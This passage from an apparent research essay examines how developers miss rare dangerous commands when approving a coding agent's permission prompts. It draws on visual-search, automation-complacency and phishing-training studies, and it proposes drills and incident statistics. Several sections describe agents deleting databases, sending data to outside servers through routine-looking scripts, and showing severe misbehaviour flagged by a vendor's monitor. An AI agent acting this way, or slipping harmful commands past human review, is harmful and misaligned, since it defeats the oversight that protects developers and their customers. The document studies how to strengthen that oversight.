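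Reviewers are partly right to want stronger evidence for a rare event. Suppose the developer in the earlier example sees 20 prompts a session. If there is one catastrophe in 2,000 sessions, one prompt in 40,000 is catastrophic. She notices an odd feature in a command that is 100 times as common in catastrophic commands as in harmless ones. If half of all commands were catastrophic, she could be 99% sure that this one was. When only one in 40,000 is, the feature raises the probability to about one in 400, so she is right to think the command is probably fine. But a one-in-400 chance of losing 400 hours is an expected loss of one hour, so she should still spend a minute checking.

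Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among radiologists, whose mistakes could be fatal. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

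The second reading was obviously a study, so the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But as Evans and colleagues point out, the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. It is hard to believe they missed cancers in that setting because they thought cancer was unimportant.

Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2% to 5% of trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) examined much rarer targets, using millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had to look for 78 different items, so they may have had too little practice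 at recognising the rarest. Developers have the same difficulty with catastrophic commands. At one prompt in 40,000, these would be sixty times rarer than the 0.15% threshold.

Haste explains some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
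|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains radiologists' mistakes, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Permission prompts are more like the pictures in the experiment, since they come quickly and repetitively. But a developer who approves a command and then realises what it does often cannot take her answer back.

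Reviewers may miss a dangerous command through inattention as well as haste. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people stop paying attention more often when there is rarely anything to find. A key for correcting mistakes would not help a reviewer who never took in the command.

The effect may be smaller for developers reviewing a coding agent's commands than in laboratory studies. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect in studies that told people after each item whether they had been right. Developers usually don't get that feedback, and learn only that nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

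### Complacency towards reliable automation

People also monitor a machine less well when it has been working reliably, which researchers call automation complacency. In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

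Developers often use coding agents so that they can do something else in the meantime, and complacency appeared when people divided their attention in this way. Giving the agent their full attention should therefore help, but it would not remove the prevalence effect, which appears even when searching is people's only task.

One advantage of a permission prompt over watching an agent work is that the prompt stays on screen until the developer answers. Under auto-approval, a dangerous command scrolls past with all the others, and the developer has to be looking at the right moment to stop it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between screening, where an image stays in view until the expert moves on, and older vigilance experiments, where people watched for signals that soon vanished.

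### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

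Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error due to chance of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue probably contributed to that fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points. Testers who approved everything without reading may have got through more prompts, which would make careless people overrepresented among those who had seen at least 50. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

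The experiment also gives little evidence of why people missed the command. Anthropic had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often, so it could not separate the effect of rarity from inattention or from a failure to recognise the danger. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so some may have understood the command and approved it because they didn't care what happened. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people miss fewer rare targets, so developers guarding their own database might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

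Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that it says blocked 89% of the same commands. Yet it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic evidently thinks a careful reviewer can do far better than 13.6%.

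A browser game in which threats were frequent offers a rough comparison. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, over more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught about two-thirds of the dangerous commands. This differs from Anthropic's result in the direction the prevalence effect predicts, but the players also knew they were looking for threats, and they saw different commands. Their suspicion led them to block a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.

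### What a prompt leaves out

Some dangerous commands look harmless even to an attentive reader. Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine. They missed 64.7% of the threats in which the agent asked to run "npm run analyze". That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and players could see it in the log just above the prompt.

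Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same difficulty outside games. They studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could be made to do so. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. Auto-approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything the user's account can do.

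These counts do not show that auto-approval is more dangerous than uninformative prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended well. Public reports are also a selective sample, and only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm. The others describe weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Failures in the software that runs the agent were a factor in 218 reports, and mistakes by the model were a factor in 168, so reviewers were not the main weak point. The software failures included filters that missed harmful commands and permission rules that were too loose or too strict.

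A developer may also not realize how much she is allowing an agent to do later. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and chooses "Always Allow" to avoid more prompts. The permission applies to the search tool, not the folder, so the agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

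Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which does not by itself show that they are careless. If one command in 1,000 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and real users, who refuse 3%, would be refusing about 30 times as many commands as they should. Users reject 39% of plans, and this contrast is more informative, though plans and prompts differ in at least three ways that could explain it.

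The most obvious reason reviewers miss a rare dangerous command is the number of prompts they see. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write that a developer may read one plan at the start of a task, but a single request to reorganise a login system can trigger dozens of approval prompts. They compare these prompts to browser security warnings, which users click through more than 90% of the time.

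A plan also describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, so the developer can compare that with what she wanted. A prompt shows her one command, often without its purpose or effects.

A developer who accepts a bad plan may waste an hour and will soon know it. Users who read plans find something to reject about two times in five. Approving a command without reading it, by contrast, almost never causes harm. Developers therefore learn from daily experience to read plans and skim approval prompts, even though the prompt may be the only place where a catastrophic command is visible.

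Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes. A vendor could find out by varying one at a time, for instance by showing a random half of users a plain statement of each command's effects. If those users caught dangerous commands more often than the other half, poor information would be part of the problem.

### The break-even value of a review

The developer in the earlier example spends five minutes a session on review, to protect against an expected loss of 12 minutes. That example assumed that her review prevents every catastrophe. If it catches only a share d of them, then:

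net benefit of reviewing = d × 12 minutes − 5 minutes

Reviewing breaks even when d is 5/12, or about 42%. The table applies the formula to the rates from the two studies, assuming each rate holds for catastrophic commands in her own work.

| Share of catastrophes caught | Source of the figure | Loss avoided per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.6 minutes | −4.4 minutes |
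| 13.6% | All testers | 1.6 minutes | −3.4 minutes |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | 2.0 minutes | −3.0 minutes |
| 42% | Break-even point | 5.0 minutes | 0 |
| 66% | Players of the browser game | 8.0 minutes | +3.0 minutes |

At a detection rate of 13.6%, reviewing would be worth five minutes only if catastrophes happened more than about once in 650 sessions, three times the assumed rate. A developer who expects to do no better than the average tester can therefore decide against reviewing even if she gives the risk its full weight. If her employer won't let her turn off the approval prompts, approving them unread is a reasonable response to a poor safeguard, but an observer couldn't tell her apart from a developer who gives catastrophes too little weight.

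But 13.6% is an average, and it may describe few testers. If 15% of testers read every prompt and caught 90% of the dangerous commands, while the other 85% read nothing, the overall rate would be 13.5%. A developer who could read like that minority would avoid 10.8 minutes of expected loss for five minutes of work. The low average would not justify skipping the prompts, because it would be the result of other people not reading them. To judge whether a developer is right to stop reading, a researcher would have to know how many dangerous commands she would catch if she tried, and whether she could keep it up at 20 prompts a session and three sessions a day, which takes her past 50 prompts every afternoon.

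She could also read only the most serious prompts. Suppose that a tenth of her prompts involve actions she could not undo, and that these account for 80% of the catastrophic risk. If she spends half a minute a session reading only those and catches half of the catastrophes among them, she avoids 4.8 minutes of expected loss. Catastrophic commands would also be eight times as common among the prompts she reads, at one in 5,000, which should make them slightly easier to notice. This works only if she can tell which prompts are serious, and that can be hard with commands like "npm run analyze".

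The calculation leaves out the ordinary mistakes she would catch while reviewing, which give her another reason to read. It also counts only her own losses. If her customers lost four times as much as she did from a deleted database, the total expected loss would be 60 minutes a session. Catching even 13.6% of catastrophes would then save 8.2 of those minutes, so her customers would want her to keep reading long after it stopped being worth her own time.

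## Simulated failures

If developers base their choices on a few remembered outcomes, a company can try to change those choices by simulating failures for them to remember. It could let an agent wipe a copy of the production database, or include a dangerous command among the day's permission prompts and not run it even if the developer approves it. Such drills can serve different purposes, and a design that works for one purpose can undermine another.

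| Aim | What the company stages | How often failures should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Teach that a kind of failure can happen | A failure or two early on, with time to see the damage | A few times in all |
| Keep reviewers alert | Fake dangerous commands scattered through ordinary work | Far more often than real ones, for as long as the work lasts |
| Convey how likely a catastrophe is | A fast replay of many sessions | Exactly as often as in reality |

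### Meeting a failure in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared hearing about failures with experiencing them. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis and a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest.

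In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had heard only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. After one missed alarm, the warned students did about as well as the trained ones. For a developer, the equivalent of that first missed alarm could be a deleted database, so it matters a great deal that training can teach the lesson beforehand.

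The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure, however. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the two kinds of training. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite arrangement, in which students met wrong diagnoses in training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent. A developer who has seen an agent delete a database in a drill might likewise check deletions carefully and still approve a script that sends customer records to an outside server.

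Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar task to test how long the effect of one failure lasts. For half of their 88 students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before giving another wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

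The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it just as carefully. Those who had met the early failure kept looking at 97% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others looked at 92%. A failure can therefore affect how much people check for longer than it affects their trust. But this experiment lasted about two hours, and even students who had met no failure checked nearly everything, so developers who have largely stopped reading prompts may respond differently.

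Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five could not say correctly what it had shown. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since training greatly reduced some errors but did not change others.

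### Keeping reviewers alert

Many airports already use threat image projection systems, which add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fake. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. The authorities keep much of the performance data secret, so most public evidence comes from laboratories.

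The same paper reports four experiments on inserted targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers scattered another 50 displays through the task, all containing a T and followed by feedback, students found more of the targets in the original displays. In the fourth experiment, people looked for two different targets. Detection of the target that made up most of the insertions rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the other's rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could be chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

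Inserting fake targets did not help people find a kind of target that was never inserted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at objects resembling the target they had seen most often. Other researchers had already found that a fake target must resemble the real one to help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a search in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of the pictures. This did not make people better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%, but a common tool did help them find a rare tool.

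Inserted targets seem to work mainly by making people expect more targets. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only during stretches with many targets use those stretches to judge how common targets are. Developers get almost no feedback on real permission prompts, so drills could strongly influence what they expect.

The effect of concentrated practice wears off quickly. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. That remedy was a series of short bursts in which half of the pictures contained a target and people got feedback on their answers. Chen and Howe describe the design as ten bursts of 40 pictures placed among 1,000 pictures of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. People then found rare targets as reliably as common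 ones, but they also raised more false alarms. In other studies, the effect of a burst faded over a few dozen pictures. A developer who sees 20 prompts a session would see a few dozen in less than a day, so an annual training day would do little for alertness.

Chen and Howe also asked whether inserting targets is a better use of time than adding a second reviewer. In their standard procedure, two people viewed every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, only one person viewed each image at first, and the time saved went to viewing extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra images, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. People caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better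 at telling images with a target from those without. A second reviewer might therefore help a company as much as drills.

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people to detect phishing using sets of emails in which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, and tested them before and after on sets with 20%. People who saw more phishing emails in training caught more of them afterwards. In later laboratory work, reported in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found that detailed feedback helped trainees more than being told only whether they were right.

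Results inside companies are much weaker. Two trials, with about 12,500 and 14,000 employees, found no useful benefit from phishing training. The larger one found signs that showing people a lesson just after they fell for a simulated email could make them more susceptible. The difference between company and laboratory results may arise because employees get a handful of simulated emails over many months, whereas laboratory trainees see many in one sitting. Employees are also busy with other work when the emails arrive, as developers are when a prompt appears.

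### Learning a probability from simulated experience

Financial researchers have used simulation to help people understand a risk whose size is already known. In an experiment in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015), people chose among financial products with different levels of protection against loss, first after reading about the possible returns and again after drawing returns at random from the same distribution. Bradbury and colleagues point out that the draws mostly repeated what participants had already read, but participants understood the risks considerably better afterwards. They also switched to riskier products and did not regret it.

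*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) reports four online studies designed to reproduce such effects in 3,804 people, some with investment experience. Simulated experience changed neither how much risk people took nor how large they thought the risk was, compared with no intervention. The other ways of explaining risk that the researchers tested had no effect either. Differences in the tasks or participants may account for the conflict with the earlier findings, but none of the several they tested explained it.

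Even where simulation worked, it led people to take more risks. Lejarraga and colleagues note that other stock-market simulations had also led people to invest more. The students who gambled against a 15% chance of a large loss overestimated how often it occurred, and developers who similarly overestimate how often coding agents cause catastrophes might relax after an accurate simulation. For some of them that would be the right response. A company that wants developers to supervise agents more closely therefore cannot assume that showing them the risk accurately will have that effect.

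The company would also need to know the true failure rate to simulate it. It could measure the rate by rerunning past tasks in isolated copies of its systems, but it would have to rerun thousands of tasks to measure a rate as low as one in 2,000.

### The dosage problem

Suppose the company did know that one unsupervised session in 2,000 ends in catastrophe, and had each developer work through a faithful simulation of 100 sessions. Then:

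chance of no catastrophe = (1,999/2,000)^100 ≈ 95%

Nineteen out of 20 developers would see 100 successes in a row, which would strengthen the impression the company wanted to correct. The twentieth would see a failure rate of at least one in 100, which is at least 20 times the true rate.

One solution is to compress many sessions into a short replay. At ten sessions a second, a developer could watch 6,000 random outcomes in ten minutes, with a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. A better version would shuffle a fixed set of 2,000 outcomes that includes exactly one catastrophe. Everyone would see the true rate within three and a half minutes, which removes sampling error but not the reliance on small samples. A developer who later recalls five of those 2,000 outcomes will almost certainly recall five successes.

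The other solution is to stage failures much more often than they really happen. The table's last column shows how often a developer who recalls five random past sessions would recall at least one failure.

| Rate of staged failures | Multiple of the true rate | Chance that 100 sessions contain none | Five-session samples with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 95% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 61% | 2.5% |
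| 1 in 50 | 40 | 13% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 0.6% | 23% |
| 1 in 8 | 250 | Almost zero | 49% |

A company would have to stage a failure in every eighth session to influence about half of her decisions. She would probably remember a staged disaster better than an ordinary session, and if she were ten times as likely to recall it, one in about 70 sessions would be enough, or roughly one every five weeks. But she may give the drill little weight because she knows she lost nothing in it. People who treat a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to take more risks afterwards, so the company should show her exactly what the command would have destroyed.

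Exaggerated drills can mislead developers about the true rate of failures. A developer who took the rate of one in 20 literally would estimate an expected loss of 20 hours a session and stop using the agent. The company can tell her that it stages failures far more often than they occur and give its best estimate of the real rate. It is uncertain how well people can distinguish the real rate from the one they experience in drills. Chen and Howe's participants knew that most of their targets were fakes, but still became more willing to report one. That helps a company that wants alert reviewers, but it suggests that frequent drills are a poor way to teach a probability.

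### False alarms, fake-looking drills and resentment

A developer who becomes more suspicious will stop more harmless commands. If one prompt in 40,000 is for a catastrophic command that would lose her 400 hours, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes per prompt. Catching an extra 10% of catastrophic commands therefore saves 0.06 minutes per prompt. If each false alarm wastes two minutes, the drills remain worthwhile as long as she stops no more than an extra 3% of harmless commands. The players who blocked a routine clean-up command 45% of the time far exceeded that limit.

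Slower reading could take up more time than false alarms. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 13.5 seconds to decide that an image contained no target under the standard procedure, and 22.8 seconds when the researchers added targets. If developers slowed down by the same amount on all 20 prompts in a session, they would lose about three minutes, and detection would have to rise by 26 percentage points to make up for it. If they slowed down only on the two prompts for actions they could not undo, they would lose 19 seconds, so drills should appear among these prompts.

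Developers may also learn to distrust a whole category of actions, such as every command that deletes something, including the harmless ones. Drills that mix in harmless commands resembling the dangerous ones, and give the same kind of feedback on them, would teach developers what to look for. A few people might give up on the agent after a frightening drill and then have no chance to learn how well it works, which is known as the hot stove effect.

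Drills lose much of their value if people can recognise them by their flaws. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 images containing fake threats. About a third of them had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene. Screeners mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

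Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake threats. If they recognised some of the fakes by their flaws, they may catch a smaller share of real threats. A fake permission prompt is easier to make convincing because it is only text, but developers would recognise it as fake if it had nothing to do with the agent's current task. Merely suspecting a drill does no harm, because the right answer to a dangerous command is the same whether or not it is a drill.

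There is less evidence on whether developers would resent the drills. Baggage screeners have told researchers that fake threats make their work more engaging, though under European rules those who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before screening again. Developers who think their employer is trying to catch them out may refuse to take part or look for ways to bypass the prompts. The company can reduce that risk by announcing the drills and promising not to use individual scores in appraisals.

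A developer's score on a few simulated failures would be unreliable. A developer who catches 60% of dangerous commands in the long run has a 17% chance of catching four or fewer out of ten. To make scores more reliable, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and using a large, representative library of threats.

### A drill for a development team

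No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether staged failures make people better at supervising coding agents or other AI assistants. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 testers, but to measure detection, not to train them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) finds that developers lack ways to calibrate how much they trust coding assistants on security. The closest result it cites is that people relied on a language model less uncritically after seeing several answers that could contradict one another. Any drill for coding agents is therefore a proposal based on other kinds of work.

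A team of ten could run one as follows:

1. **A staged loss.** Each developer spends a morning with the agent in a copy of the team's systems. Halfway through a routine task, the agent follows a script: it finds a credential in an unrelated file and deletes the copied database. The developer has to restore the data and list which customers would have noticed. A second exercise stages a leak of customer records, because a lesson about one kind of failure may not carry over to another.
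2. **Fake prompts.** About once a week, at an unpredictable moment, the software shows a dangerous command just before a real request for an action that could not be undone. The command suits the task in progress and comes from a library based on real incidents. It never runs, and the agent never sees the answer.
3. **Harmless lookalikes.** Equally often, the software shows a safe command that resembles a dangerous one.
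4. **Feedback.** After each answer, the developer sees what the command would have done and which detail revealed it. The real request then appears.

A developer who runs 15 sessions a week sees about 300 prompts, of which perhaps 30 involve actions she could not undo. Adding one fake a week would raise the share of dangerous commands among those 30 or so prompts from about one in 5,000 to one in 31. In the experiments with letters, the insertions made up between a sixth and a quarter of all displays. Matching that rate would take six to ten fakes a week. Nobody knows whether one a week is enough, so the company could try different rates.

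The benefit might be small. Suppose the prompts for actions she cannot undo carry 80% of the catastrophic risk, and drills improve her detection by 8.4 percentage points, as in the fourth experiment. She would then avoid about 12 minutes of expected loss a week. The fake and the lookalike might take a minute each, and reading 30 prompts more slowly would add almost five minutes. That leaves a gain of about five minutes a week, before counting false alarms and the work of building the library.

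To find out whether the drill works, the company should randomly assign some developers to start it now and the rest to start three months later. At the end of those three months, every developer would get two new dangerous commands, one of a kind used in the drills and one of a kind never used, with no feedback on either. If untrained developers catch 13.6% of such commands, the company would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 325 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%. A team of ten cannot learn much from its own results and would have to pool them with other teams'.

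The company should also record how many harmless commands each group refuses, how long its members take to respond to prompts, and how many stop using the agent. Repeating the test with the trained group three months after the drills end would show how much of the benefit has faded.

The number of dangerous commands developers catch would not by itself show whether the drills had changed how much weight they give to a catastrophe. A developer who uses auto-approval never sees the fake prompts, so only the staged loss can influence her. The company would therefore need to compare how often each group lets agents run unwatched with access to live data. If trained developers caught more dangerous commands but left agents alone just as often, the drills would have taught them to recognise a danger without making them act as if it were more likely.

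## Incident statistics and numerical warnings

Incident statistics can show a developer the outcomes of thousands of sessions she never ran, including the catastrophes that most developers have not experienced, but unlike a drill they don't give her a failure to remember. If she takes risks because she has seen too little, accurate statistics should make her more careful. But if she relies on the few sessions she remembers, she may believe the statistics and still take the same risks.

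### What a pooled number can repair

A catastrophe rate estimated from k independent catastrophes has a standard error of about 1/√k of its value, so getting the error down to 20% takes about 25 catastrophes. At the assumed rate of one in 2,000 sessions, 25 catastrophes would take about 50,000 sessions. A developer who runs 750 sessions a year would need about 67 years to run that many, while a thousand such developers together would need about 17 working days.

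If a developer bases her estimate of the risk on 25 catastrophes in 50,000 sessions, her own year of 750 clean sessions should hardly affect it. Adding them changes the estimate from one in 2,000 to one in 2,030.

This assumes that her work is about as risky as everyone else's. Suppose that a tenth of developers give their agents access to live data and face a catastrophe rate of one in 200 sessions, while the rest face no risk. The average is still one in 2,000. But a developer in the high-risk group has only a 2.3% chance of getting through 750 sessions without a catastrophe. If a developer has done so and does not know which group she is in, she should estimate about a 0.26% chance that she is in the high-risk group, which puts her own risk at about one in 77,000 sessions. She would be right to disregard the company's average as long as her work stays the same.

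Developers are therefore sometimes right to say that a statistic doesn't apply to them. A company can address this by publishing separate incident rates for different kinds of work, especially for agents with and without access to live data.

### What the incident databases count

The public record for AI agents consists mostly of lists of things that went wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched 3,754 records in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which both collect public reports of harm or controversy involving AI. They used a broad definition of an agent and kept 695 incidents. In 453 of these, a person took part in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, including the PocketOS deletion, the agent took the lead.

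An incident count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = sessions × rate per session × share of incidents that someone records

Suppose, with invented figures, that the databases add 100 catastrophic actions by coding agents in a year when developers ran 100 million sessions. If the databases record one catastrophe in ten, the true rate is one in 100,000 sessions, and five minutes of supervision per session is a waste of time. If they record only one in 1,000, the true rate is one in 1,000 sessions, and effective supervision is well worth the time. The 100 reports are consistent with both rates. A rising count does not show that agents are becoming more dangerous, either. If the count doubles while use grows tenfold, the rate has fallen by 80%, provided that people report the same share of incidents as before.

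Wang and colleagues say that their counts do not measure how common any kind of failure is. The public record may overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news stories, and it rarely includes failures that an organisation caught internally. Their search also missed some relevant records. When they checked 280 of the records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the analysis.

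The overlap between the databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents they miss. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20, the other had 16, and only six were in both. The first database therefore had 38% of the incidents in the second. If the two collected their cases independently, the first would have about 38% of all such incidents, which puts the total at about 53, compared with the 30 that at least one of them recorded. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is probably too low because the databases draw on much of the same press coverage. It also can't account for incidents that nobody made public.

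The entries also omit information a developer needs to choose a safeguard. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. In 60 of the 695 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and the agent was taking the lead in 54 of these. This is consistent with the idea that autonomy leaves less time to react, but a count alone cannot show how much risk autonomy adds.

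OpenAI's rerun of its past coding tasks comes closer to a usable statistic, because both the failures and the total come from the same tasks. The company's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in about one task in 740 for the older model and one in 1,600 for the newer one. These are flags in a simulation, and most such misbehaviour may do no lasting damage, so they are not rates of catastrophe. Vendors have the session counts needed to turn reports of real damage into rates. Until vendors publish those counts, the databases are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

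### Summaries in which nothing happened

Even complete and accurate statistics, reported regularly, could make developers less careful. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries*, had people choose repeatedly among several safe and risky options. Some also received regular summaries of past outcomes, covering either all the options or one picked at random. In all three experiments, both kinds of summary made people underweight rare events more.

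Prospect theory predicts the opposite, because people tend to overweight a rare event that they read about. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people respond to how often things happen. Most summaries don't include a rare disaster, and each one that doesn't adds to the impression that the risky option is fine.

The experiment with three villages, described earlier, was originally a test of the same idea. One group of students learned only whether a disaster had hit their own house, another learned about every house in their village, and a third learned about all the villages. In an article published by UNSW, the psychologist Ben Newell reports that the third group took the most risks. He thinks the extra information taught them that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas". The odds support this explanation, since in about 89% of rounds the third group would have learned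 that neither risky village had suffered any damage.

Liang and colleagues report that a later registered replication with 242 students, its methods fixed in advance, did not find the predicted increase in risk-taking. The same comparison in the two original experiments had included 120 students in total. In two further experiments, the map marked damaged houses in red for 50 rounds as a record of past disasters, but this had no detectable effect on how much risk students took. The three-village experiments are therefore weak evidence that disaster news makes people reckless, and they provide no evidence that it makes them more cautious.

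The more often a company reports its figures, the smaller the share of reports that contain a catastrophe. At the assumed rate, a team of ten developers who run 30 sessions a day would read "no catastrophes" in 98.5% of daily reports but in only about 2% of yearly reports. Over a year, the daily reports contain the same information as the yearly one, but a developer who gets them will have read roughly 250 reports, all but three or four of them reassuring. Newell likewise recommends telling the public how many disasters struck over a span of decades.

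### Accurate odds alongside experience

In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff group people by whether they have only descriptions of a risk, only experience of it, both, or neither. Experiments on the description-experience gap compare the first two groups.

A developer who has used an agent for a year and then reads the company's incident statistics has both experience and a description of the risk. Hertwig and Wulff conclude from the research that when the two conflict, people often rely on experience and sometimes ignore the description altogether. In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) found that people who had a description of a gamble and also saw the outcomes of their choices behaved much like people who saw only the outcomes.

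*The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* (Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which showing people the correct odds barely changed their choices. Eighty students faced the choice that Barron and Yechiam had used, between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Half of them saw the exact odds on the screen throughout. These students gambled 71% of the time, compared with 70% for those who never saw the odds. The students who saw the odds also estimated the chance of a loss in the next round at 28% on average, even though the screen showed 15%.

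The odds did affect how students reacted to a loss. Students who couldn't see the odds gambled less often just after a loss (60% of the time, against 72% otherwise), while students who could see them gambled about 70% of the time in both cases. If developers react the same way, a company that publishes a low accident rate just after an accident may cut short their caution.

Feedback can also weaken a description's initial influence on people's choices. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes repeated choices between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. People chose the gamble 49% of the time before they saw any outcomes, and 65% of the time after five rounds with feedback. This modest shift is understandable, because 77% of people would have seen no loss in five rounds.

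Descriptions were unlikely to change people's choices in these experiments, because the two options were equally good on average and the odds gave no reason to prefer the sure loss. The students who had the odds on screen also each saw the large loss 18 times, so the description was redundant. But a developer who has gone a year without an incident can learn something new from the company's figure, because it concerns an event she has never experienced. An earlier experiment that Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues summarise found that people relied mainly on experience but did respond to descriptions that contained new information.

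*Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (2018) found that the influence of descriptions neither rose nor fell steadily as tasks became more complex. It suggests that short, simple warning labels can prompt safer behaviour in complex settings, and choosing a coding agent's permissions is surely one.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

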